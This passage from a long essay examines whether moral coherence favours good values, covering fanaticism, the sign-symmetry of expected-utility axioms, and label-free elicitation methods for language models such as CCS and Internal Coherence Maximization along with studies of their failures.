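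This is a good reason to examine one's values, but it doesn't particularly favor simple ones. If a person's values are complicated, an accurate description of them will be too. Carlsmith accepts this, and warns that people can have a false picture of themselves as a whole, citing total utilitarians as an example. He also sees a drawback in retreating to "it's a mess", since people with no clear view of what they stand for will find it hard to endorse or change it.

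### When simplicity outweighs intuition

Zhao is more sceptical in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*. He uses "radical moral theorizing" to mean the search for a consistent, simple and explanatorily deep moral theory, even where this means overruling many of our existing judgments. Utilitarianism is a typical product. He argues that realists can justify this kind of theorizing but anti-realists probably can't.

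The realist's justification is probabilistic. Suppose we are considering ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, and each is either wrong or permissible. If there could be a separate, unrelated duty against each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong. If a single feature made acts wrong, and there were twenty candidates for that feature, there would be only twenty patterns. Suppose also that the patterns under each hypothesis are equally likely, and that one of the twenty matches our judgments. Those judgments then have a probability of 1/20 under the single-feature hypothesis and 1/1,024 under the other, so they favour the single-feature hypothesis by about 51 to 1.

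That is a large factor, but it depends on treating the unrelated duties like coin tosses. A realist who thought the moral truth was likely to be complicated could start with odds that cancelled the factor out. The other important question is how far to trust our existing judgments when the simple theory contradicts them. W. D. Ross thought the basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, so he kept a list of several. Michael Huemer suspects that many intuitions come from bias and is more willing to overrule them.

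An anti-realist can't say that simple theories are more likely to match the moral facts. Zhao considers what else she might say:

- Simple theories are easier to use. But people usually make everyday moral judgments without effort, while working out which act maximises happiness can be extremely hard.
- It is unfair to treat cases differently without a deeper explanation, as when a slaveholder decides whom to help by skin colour. But most of us accept some unexplained distinctions on reflection, such as that between drowning a man and failing to save him. A consequentialist has to leave at least one distinction unexplained as well.
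- She just likes general principles. Zhao thinks it would be wrongfully self-assertive to condemn other people on the strength of a taste they don't share.

Bennett, whom Zhao quotes as having this taste, wrote in a later book that it seemed to come from his wish "to be whole and interconnected in my person". He had also given the best-known defence of Huckleberry Finn, who was saved by lacking that wholeness.

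Zhao concludes that if realism is false, moral philosophy may have to leave everything roughly as it is. He allows local repairs where people's judgments conflict badly or rest on distinctions they reject on reflection. A long list of duties with careful exceptions can avoid contradiction, so if he is right, the pressure towards extreme views comes less from the ban on contradiction than from the demand that judgments support one another. ICM's mutual predictability score imposes a version of that demand.

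### Tiny chances of enormous value

Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for something quite different from Hare's Nazi. Decision-theoretic fanaticism is a view about risk, and a gentle person who cares only about saving lives can hold it. It says that for every probability ε above zero, however small, and every modest value v, there is some value V large enough that

(V with probability ε, otherwise nothing) is better than (v for certain)

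Anyone who ranks gambles by expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept that a tiny probability ε of getting a large enough value V is better than getting a smaller value v for certain, because εV is greater than v whenever V is greater than v/ε.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values". You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so it multiplies the expected years by 9.99.

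| Exchanges | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.007 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0000000000000000000002 |

Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such gambles has to be reckless, timid or intransitive. On a reckless theory, the final ticket is better than the first. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no gain, however large, makes up for a slightly smaller chance of getting it. On an intransitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

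Hayden Wilkinson argues in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) that the alternatives to recklessness are worse than they look. The obvious timid view puts a ceiling on total value, so that extra happy lives add less and less as the total approaches it. But then the value of a gamble depends on how much happiness the world already contains. A donor choosing between a charity that will certainly save one life and research with a minute chance of creating trillions of good lives might have to find out how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson adds that she may have to make choices she knows she would reject if she learned more. He concludes that accepting fanaticism is better, while Beckstead and Thomas treat the problem as a paradox in which every option is unpleasant.

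The argument relies heavily on transitivity, as it did with the lizards, and it doesn't require the prize to be good. Reversing every preference leaves the structure unchanged, so Caligula could collect tickets for years of other people's agony. If he were coherent and there were no upper limit on how much an outcome could be worth to him, he would give up the certain torture of one senator for a negligible chance of torturing a whole galaxy.

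Most people would probably accept the devil's first few offers and refuse long before the five-thousandth, without being able to say why they stopped there. Suppose a developer trained a model to make its answers about these tickets transitive. The model could comply by taking every exchange, or by refusing one early on and keeping a ticket that will probably work. Both policies would get the same transitivity score.

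## What can be proved about coherence scores

Caligula could bargain for tickets to other people's agony because reversing every preference leaves the structure of an ordering unchanged. This holds for preferences in general. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational choice among gambles. Textbooks usually give four:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
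- Transitivity, which applies to indifference as well as to preference.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then any given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

Anyone who satisfies all four ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, u.

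Now take a nurse who satisfies the axioms, and imagine an agent who ranks every pair of gambles the other way round. He can compare any two gambles because she can. If he puts A above B and B above C, then she puts C above B and B above A. She must therefore put C above A, which means that he puts A above C. A mixture that she finds exactly as good as B is exactly as good as B for him too. And since mixing in C never changes her order, it never changes the reverse of her order. His utility function is hers with the sign changed:

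E_A[u] ≥ E_B[u] exactly when E_A[−u] ≤ E_B[−u]

Suppose the nurse values no pain at 10, mild pain at 6 and agony at 0. She prefers certain mild pain, worth 6, to an even chance of no pain or agony, worth 5. Her opposite prefers the gamble, because −5 is more than −6. He can share all her factual beliefs, since reversing her values doesn't change any probabilities. Nobody can draw him into a losing cycle of trades either, because the same cycle in reverse would work on her. Any test that uses only these axioms must pass both of them or neither.

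Requiring impartiality doesn't exclude the nurse's opposite. Let w₁, w₂, …, wₙ be the welfare of each person, and suppose the nurse ranks outcomes by the total and her opposite ranks them by minus the total. If two people exchange places, neither quantity changes, so both rankings are impartial. Her opposite wants everyone to suffer, including himself, much as Hare's Nazi would accept his own death.

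The Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone, does exclude him. He ranks outcomes by minus total welfare, so he prefers an outcome in which everyone is worse off.

| Ranks outcomes by | Expected-utility axioms | Impartial between people | Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minus total welfare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Own welfare (the egoist) | Yes | No | Yes |
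| Own welfare minus everyone else's (Caligula) | Yes | No | No |

The egoist satisfies the principle because anything that is better for everyone is better for him. He would fail a stronger version, which also favours outcomes that are better for some people and worse for nobody, since he is indifferent when only other people gain.

The Pareto principle is a moral premise, however obvious it looks, because it says that people's welfare counts in favour of an outcome, which Caligula denies. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 helps to show this. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, and so do those of a social planner, who is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everybody else is. The planner must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the weights may be negative. To guarantee that they are all positive, one has to assume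 also that the planner prefers an outcome that some people prefer and nobody opposes.

### Swapping accepted and rejected claims

Sets of judgments can have the same symmetry. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, start with a set of elements, such as moral principles and verdicts on particular cases. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, a negative constraint links two that conflict, and each constraint has a weight. The task is to divide the elements into an accepted group and a rejected group. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements in the same group, and a negative constraint if it separates them. The coherence of the division, W, is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies. Thagard and Verbeurgt count Rawls's reflective equilibrium among many problems of this form.

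In an example with invented weights, the principle that cruelty is wrong supports the verdict that it is wrong to torture the senator (weight 3). Both conflict with the claim that an emperor may torture whomever he likes, the verdict more strongly (weight 2) than the principle (weight 1). Accepting the principle and the verdict and rejecting the claim about the emperor satisfies every constraint, so W is 6. Rejecting the first two and accepting the third also gives 6. Swapping all the accepted and rejected claims never changes W, because whether a constraint is satisfied depends only on whether its two claims are on the same side, which the swap doesn't change.

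Thagard's theory of how scientists choose hypotheses avoids the tie by giving reports of observations a degree of acceptability of their own, regardless of what else they fit. If we add a weight of 1 for accepting the verdict about the senator, the humane division wins by 7 to 6, but if we add it for accepting the emperor's privilege instead, the cruel division wins by the same margin. Scientists can explain why observations deserve priority. In ethics, the obvious claims to prioritize are our considered judgments, but Brandt objected that nobody had shown why those should be credible to begin with.

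Finding the best division is also hard. A hundred claims allow 2¹⁰⁰ divisions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case exactly unless P equals NP. Practical programs therefore approximate, often by improving a first guess step by step. When two opposite solutions score equally well, the first guess may determine which one the program reaches.

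### Contrast-Consistent Search and the proof against it

Researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to identify the knowledge stored in language models, as distinct from what the models write. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS turns a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". It records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, as the model processes each statement. It then subtracts the average activations for "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No" statements, so that it doesn't merely detect the last word. Finally, it trains a probe, a small formula that converts activations into a probability that the statement is true.

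Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. For each question, the probe's loss, which training tries to make small, is

( p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) )² + min( p⁺, p⁻ )²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Neither term uses labels for which statements are true.

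Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would meet these conditions. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after calibration. When the researchers put absurd answers into one model's prompt, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose slightly.

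The loss does not determine which group of statements is the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, but they also described a way to identify the true group. If two statements land in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement and joining them with "or" must give a true one. This would expose a probe that had swapped "true" and "false", but not Caligula, whose opinions on compound statements follow from his opinions on their parts, just as anyone else's do. He rejects "torture is good and mercy is good" because he rejects its second half.

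Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind then showed, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), that answers can minimize the loss without being true. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss becomes (h − h)², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The loss is therefore as low as it can be whether h records the facts, Caligula's opinions or the results of tossing a coin.

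Their second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. You can take any such probe and replace both probabilities p with 1 − p on the questions where you want a different answer. The first term doesn't change, since the quantity inside the square only changes sign. The second term can change, because the original loss penalises high probabilities more than low ones for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues correct this, and with the corrected loss the altered probe scores exactly as well as the original probe.

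The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that they could be as simple as the probe CCS uses. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

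In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Other unsupervised methods were less affected.

Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem. Features that represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs will also satisfy tests of consistency. The same would presumably be true of a well-written tyrant in a novel. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the problem in terms of salience. The subtraction step in CCS removes the most salient difference between the two statements,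 but the next most salient difference needn't be knowledge.

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, later co-wrote the paper on Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) with Wen and colleagues. They accept that many prominent features can satisfy logical constraints, so they added mutual predictability. This helped a great deal in practice. ICM scored 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0 for CCS, and 77.0 per cent on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 67.0 for CCS.

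### Three outlooks on six pairs of claims

When competing outlooks are free of contradiction, only mutual predictability can separate their scores. The table covers six claims about what you ought to do, each paired with its denial, which makes twelve claims in all. It gives the label of the first claim in each pair, and the denial always gets the opposite label. The probabilities in the second-to-last row are invented.

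| You ought to… | Humane | Cruel | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| return a wallet that nobody saw you find | True | False | False |
| warn a business rival that the bridge ahead is down | True | False | False |
| pay a tax for orphans that you could safely evade | True | False | False |
| keep your word to your best customer | True | False | True |
| give a paying patient her painkillers | True | False | True |
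| leave a stranger alone while the police are watching | True | False | True |
| *Probability of each label, given the other eleven* | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| *ICM score U, with α = 50* | −30.8 | −214.0 | −133.9 |

Every pair has one True and one False, so all three columns have zero contradictions. The humane score is 50 × 12 × ln 0.95, and the other two are calculated the same way. A different α would change the size of the gaps between scores but not their order. The humane outlook scores highest because its labels are the easiest for this imaginary model to predict.

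A real model might not behave this way. The 0.70 figure is based on the assumption that, even after eleven cruel labels, the model still assigns a substantial probability to a kind twelfth label. But the label on each claim determines the label on its denial. A model that used this pattern could predict all twelve labels with a probability of 0.99 under any of the three outlooks, and each outlook would then score −6.0.

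The cruel column is the humane column with every label flipped. Flipping always preserves consistency for pairs like these, but not for questions where exactly one of three answers is right. Suppose you must spare, exile or torture a senator, and exactly one of these is right. The humane labels are True for sparing him and False for the other two. Flipping them makes both exile and torture right, which is a contradiction. Caligula avoids it by labelling torture True and the other two False. Questions with three answers therefore rule out the exact opposite of the humane labelling, but they still allow three consistent labellings, including Caligula's.

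### Ten judgments that agree

Agreement can still be evidence. If several witnesses separately tell a detective that the thief had red hair, he probably did. The philosophers Erik Olsson, and Luc Bovens with Stephan Hartmann, have used models of witnesses to study when coherence makes claims more likely to be true. In a simple version, a claim starts with even odds, and ten judges consider it independently. Each gets it right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. If all ten say that it is true, the odds in its favour become

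( r / (1 − r) )¹⁰

| Reliability of each judge | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 58 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 40% | about 1 to 58 | 0.02 |

Ten slightly reliable judges are therefore very persuasive together, while ten slightly unreliable ones are good evidence for the opposite of what they say.

We can't tell from the agreement which kind of judges they are. If each judge has reliability r, the probability that all ten agree, one way or the other, is r¹⁰ + (1 − r)¹⁰. This is about 0.6 per cent whether each judge is 60 or 40 per cent reliable. For judges who guess it is about 0.2 per cent, so unanimity does suggest that they are responding to something. But a person who thought 60 and 40 per cent equally likely would still have to give the claim a probability of 0.5 after hearing all ten. To do better, she needs evidence about their reliability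 that doesn't come from their agreement. Street thinks realists lack such evidence for moral judgments.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the judges are not independent. If nine of the ten judges copied the first, their ten verdicts are no more evidence than one, and the probability of the claim rises only to 0.6. A language model's moral judgments all come from the same weights and training text, so they are probably closer to copies than to independent verdicts.

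Some philosophers have tried to define a measure of coherence from probabilities. Tomoji Shogenji divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Olsson divides it by the probability that at least one of them is true. Neta objects that such scores depend on how the same content is divided into claims. Suppose there are five independent claims, each with a probability of one half. Shogenji's measure gives them a score of 1. If all five are combined into one long claim and the second of the original claims is listed beside it, the score doubles, although the content is the same. On Olsson's measure, the original five score 1/31, but the long claim listed twice scores 1. Neta cites a 2007 proof by Luca Moretti and Ken Akiba that all the formal measures proposed by then have this defect. A fanatic's creed could therefore score higher or lower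 depending on how a developer divided it into sentences.

Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, also proved that under any measure of coherence, the more coherent of two sets of reports is not always more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are equally reliable and the two sets were equally probable beforehand.

### Coherence as a pull towards the prior

If agreement alone proves so little, it is puzzling that methods like ICM improve a model's accuracy at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation: the right answers come from pretraining. They define a policy, π, as one answer to every question under consideration, and its coherence as

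χ(π) = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the answers, and the probabilities come from the pretrained model. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together. In theory the order of the questions does not affect the sum, though for real language models this is only approximately true.

The most coherent policy can differ from the one that picks the likeliest answer to each question. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. Suppose that 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. Another 35 per cent put mustard on their burgers, but only half of these have ketchup on their fries, and the other half have something else. Mustard is the more popular choice for burgers, yet mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. Similarly, a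 moral outlook could be the most probable combination of verdicts even if, for most of the questions it covers, the model would find a different verdict likelier when considering that question alone.

Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in reply to the other, searches for coherent policies. ICM is closely related, but its mutual predictability score measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, whereas χ uses only the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to favour similar policies when there are many questions and further answers hardly change the model's predictions.

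But the difference can matter for moral outlooks. Suppose a pretrained model assigns probability 0.90 to the author of a list of moral answers being humane, 0.09 to the author being egoistic and 0.01 to the author being cruel, and that each kind of author gives its characteristic answer 99 per cent of the time to each of the six questions above. These numbers are also invented, and the example omits the denials.

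| Outlook | Coherence χ, in bits | Mutual predictability, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Humane | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Egoist | −3.6 | −0.1 |
| Cruel | −6.7 | −0.1 |

Given five cruel answers, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the author being cruel, and so a high probability to the sixth cruel answer. Mutual predictability therefore hardly distinguishes the three outlooks. Coherence distinguishes them because it also counts the low probability the model assigns to the first cruel answers. ICM might still arrive at the humane labels, since it begins with few labels and adds the most likely one at each step, but that result would come from the search path rather than the score.

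Qiu and colleagues interpret coherence as a form of regularization, a penalty that stops a learner from fitting a few examples with a needlessly complicated rule. Suppose that a developer knows the right answers to N questions. The method chooses the policy with the highest value of

(share of the N answers that π matches) − √( ( −2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ) ) / 2N )

P(π) is the prior probability of the policy, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The term −log₂ P(π) is the number of bits needed to describe the policy in a code that assigns shorter descriptions to more probable policies. With 100 known answers and δ = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.37 for a 10-bit policy and 0.49 for a 20-bit policy. The 20-bit policy is therefore preferred only if it matches at least 12 more of the 100 answers than the 10-bit policy does.

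"Complicated" here means improbable under the prior. A messy list of duties that most people accept may take fewer bits to encode than a single-principle creed that few people have ever held. Coherence of this kind favours whatever is already probable under the pretrained model, which needn't be the simple theories that Zhao distrusts.

The main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns which prior to use. Let D be the distribution from which the correct policies come, and let Q be any distribution over policies. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen policy is at least

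E_Q[accuracy] − √( 2 log₂(1/δ) / N ) − √( 2 / (N log₂(1/δ)) ) · ( H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P) )

apart from a correction that vanishes as δ shrinks. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. KL(Q ‖ P) is the number of extra bits one needs, on average, to describe policies from Q in a code designed for P, and it is zero when P and Q are the same. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of H(Q), but the proof requires this one, and the choice of prior doesn't depend on it.) Only the KL term involves the prior. If Q is D, or a sharpened version of D, the guarantee is therefore strongest when the prior is as close as possible to D. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice, because it has learned from the largest available sample.

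The theorem needs strong assumptions. The known answers must be correct and come from randomly drawn questions, and log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the typical number of bits in a policy. If policies take about 100 bits, one might set log₂(1/δ) to 1,000, but then the first square root alone exceeds 1 unless N is more than 2,000, which makes the guaranteed accuracy negative and therefore uninformative. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that improving a lower bound doesn't show that a method is the best in practice, and they haven't compared coherence with other kinds of regularization. Pure consistency training also has no known answers to use. Qiu and colleagues suggest that optimizing coherence alone can achieve the same result, because the prior already encodes its training data, but they offer this as a conjecture.

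The pull towards the prior does seem to help in mathematics. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school problems based on its other answers. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent on those problems and from roughly 30 to 40 per cent on others. People who write out arithmetic mostly get it right, so a model of what they write is a fair guide to the correct answers.

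For moral questions, it is less clear what D should be. If D is the distribution of moral opinions in human writing, "accuracy" means agreement with the people who wrote the text, and a pretrained model is a good prior by construction. If D is supposed to yield correct moral judgments, we must also assume that human writing lies close to them. The theorem can't support that assumption, because it has the same symmetry as the expected-utility axioms. If we swap the humane and cruel answers to every question in D, the prior and the known answers, every quantity in the formula stays the same, so the guarantee is just as good for a model that learned from sadists and will be tested on sadists' answers.

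Qiu and colleagues discuss whether coherence optimization could settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They think the prior makes this unlikely if the true policy is more coherent than an average policy drawn from the prior. If it isn't, they accept that the method may converge on such a falsehood. Their moral example is slavery. They argue that its defenders came into conflict with new "observations" such as the idea of universal human rights. But that idea is a moral claim, and a slaveholder could restore consistency by rejecting it, just as Huck Finn could have restored it by hardening his heart.

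One experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that the winning outlook needn't be the one that most answers start with. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the model kept rewriting its answers in light of the others. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which made up only a quarter of the total and barely changed. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call the set-up lightly cherry-picked, and two others gave less consistent results. The experiment also measured style rather than values.

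## Experiments that train models on the consistency of their moral judgments

If optimising coherence mainly pulls a model towards what its training text made probable, a model trained on ordinary human writing should end up with fairly ordinary moral opinions. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in January 2026 using Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the labels that a pretrained model can best predict from one another. They ran ICM on moral questions with four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B.

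ICM is slow, so the researchers used samples of 2,024 judgments from the Norm Bank and 1,024 scenarios from each of four parts of ETHICS. A typical Norm Bank item is the claim that it's polite to quit a job with no notice, which the model must label True or False. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions directly to the pretrained models and to the chat versions that developers had already trained to be good assistants.

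On the Norm Bank, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than guessing when asked directly, and the larger Llama got about 75 per cent right. ICM's labels were at least 81 per cent accurate for all four models, which was higher than any chat version scored.

The gains on ETHICS depended on the kind of question. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent on commonsense cases, such as whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. It rose from about 58 to 80 per cent on questions about duty and justice, but only from 52 to 60 per cent on utilitarian ones. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent on commonsense cases and from 49 to 60 per cent on utilitarian ones.

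The utilitarian questions are about which of two events is more pleasant, not whether to sacrifice one person for five. In one example, the choice is between playing hide-and-seek with a little brother who giggles whenever you catch him and playing with one who then takes a nap without whining. Someone could find that hard to answer without having any view on utilitarianism, so it would be wrong to infer that coherence pulls models away from utilitarianism.

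"Accuracy" here means agreement with human annotators, so a model that copied a mistake they shared would score higher than one that corrected it.

The results also don't show whether a model cares about being polite or merely knows what politeness is. Caligula makes no factual errors, so he knows that it's rude to quit without notice and that most people think it wrong to poison a dog. On Street's view, he could even agree that *morality* forbids what he does. He would do very well on many of these questions if he answered them honestly.

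### The human-rights test

Alizadeh and colleagues also used a test that combines 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. This gives 8,094 statements, for example, that women have the right to equal pay. A model fails on a statement if its answer goes against the declaration. The pretrained models failed on 11.97 per cent of statements on average and the chat models on 9.85 per cent. With ICM the figure was 4.1 per cent. ICM helped most with statements about appearance, race, continent of origin and social class, and least with those about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

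Some of the failures may not be moral failures. A model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country might be describing North Korean law. All the models failed less often when the statement was that people *should* have the right.

ICM may also do well on this test for a reason that has little to do with morals. The test repeats each right 213 times and changes only the group, and uniform answers are easy to predict from one another. Favouring uniform answers is useful if a model grants property rights to the rich but not to the poor, but denying the right to everybody would be just as uniform. ICM presumably led to answers that grant it because the models' training data contained much more text in favour of human rights than against them.

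### Training assistants without human labels

Labelling moral claims doesn't by itself change how a model behaves, so Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM's labels on 4,000 Norm Bank examples to train a reward model, which scores other models' answers. This reward model labelled the rest of the set of about 199,000 examples, and they trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model agreed with the human annotators 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of the time. They then trained one assistant to get high scores from it and another to get high scores from a reward model based on human labels. The assistant trained without human labels won 71.7 per cent of the comparisons, but Alizadeh and colleagues don't say who or what judged them, so this figure is hard to interpret.

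Wen and colleagues had already done something similar in 2025 with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's best models. They collected 5,000 pairs of replies and had ICM label claims that one reply was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. The replies were too long to fit into a single prompt, so they adapted the method:

1. The model labels all the pairs by itself.
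2. The program divides the pairs into groups. For each group, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the other groups and uses that copy to relabel the group.
3. Where two labels contradict each other, the program keeps the one the model is more confident about and changes the other.
4. It repeats the relabelling several times.

A reward model trained on the final labels then guided 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues compared the resulting assistant with one trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants about the same average score. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

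This is an impressive result, but Wen and colleagues chose the three qualities and named them in the prompt, so the model only had to recognise which reply had more of them. They say that people would still need to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. The experiment therefore shows that a pretrained model can apply the concept of harmlessness without labelled examples, but not that coherence would have led the model to harmlessness if they had asked it only which reply was "better".

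### The poems about the sun

ICM failed in an experiment with pairs of poems. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the pairs so that exactly one poem in each mentioned the sun, and they stipulated that this poem was always the better one. In the prompt, they asked Llama-3.1-70B only to judge which poem was better.

The preference is coherent, since it determines an answer for every pair and those answers never conflict. A reader who had seen enough of the labels could work out the rest. ICM missed the preference only because it wasn't already prominent in the model.

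That limit is more reassuring about Street's man who lives to count blades of grass than about Caligula, the egoist and the fanatic. Few people have written in praise of counting grass, but people have written about tyrants, misers and zealots for thousands of years, and any large pretrained model can predict how such characters will talk. Their outlooks are improbable when nobody has mentioned them, but a prompt can make them more likely.

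### Choosing an outlook by naming it

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used prompts to steer ICM towards the views of particular groups. Each prompt named one of 13 countries or one of three American political affiliations, and ICM labelled survey questions as members of that group would supposedly answer them. The chat version of the model then used these labelled questions as examples when it predicted the group's answers to other questions.

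With Llama-3.1-70B, the predictions matched each group's most common answer 71.7 per cent of the time for the countries and 81.9 per cent for the political groups. When Mahbub and colleagues used the groups' real answers as examples instead, the figures were 71.2 and 81.0 per cent.

ICM improved the predictions for both Democrats and Republicans, although the two groups disagree on many of the questions. The same coherence requirement helped the model work out which opinions go together in each case, while the prompt determined which group's opinions it predicted.

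Mahbub and colleagues also altered some of ICM's labels at random, so that the labels were exactly as accurate overall but less consistent with each other. The predictions got worse by about eight percentage points on both surveys. A model seems to learn more from examples that express a single outlook than from equally accurate examples that are less consistent. If so, this probably holds for bad outlooks too, and twenty judgments that all suit a cruel character would teach a model more cruelty than twenty of which only some do.

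The method worked less well for some countries, possibly because the training text contained less from them. It did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues supplied the real answers to four questions on which the model was least certain and had ICM redo the other labels. Accuracy rose by more than thirty points, to 70 per cent, even though the new labels scored lower on coherence than the original ones.

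None of the groups was cruel or fanatical. The same experiment could easily be run with a prompt that named Caligula, and given these results, ICM would probably produce a reasonably accurate set of his opinions.

### Stress tests

Even if a developer leaves Caligula out of the prompt, the most prominent outlook in a model may not be the one the prompt asks for. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, summarise experiments designed to make label-free methods fail, including the one in which most methods sorted political statements by ideology when asked to sort them by truth.

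They didn't test ICM itself. The closest method they tested was bootstrapping, which takes less compute. In bootstrapping, a model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, labels again, and so on. They had already found that it often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports a test that used school mathematics problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. The prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Changing the tense of one solution lowered it by less than two points for most methods, and adding stray punctuation by less than five, apparently because punctuation is much less prominent to a language model than a character's opinion.

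In a test more relevant to morals, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics with political claims that liberals and conservatives dispute. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. Every label-free method they tried was at least roughly as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. Bootstrapping ended up labelling all the liberal answers as correct.

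Many readers will think most of those answers are correct. But the method's only evidence for them was what the model already rated as likely, and it turned a leaning into a rule without exceptions. If a model's training text leaned towards something nastier, the same method could presumably turn that into a rule too.

Canavan and colleagues tried adding some easy questions with known answers, and also tried combining many different probes of the model's activations. Each remedy helped sometimes, but not reliably.

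ICM's published results are also open to some doubt. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce two of them with the original code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before ICM had finished labelling 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right, and other researchers reported similar problems. One could stop the search when accuracy peaks, but identifying that point requires known answers.

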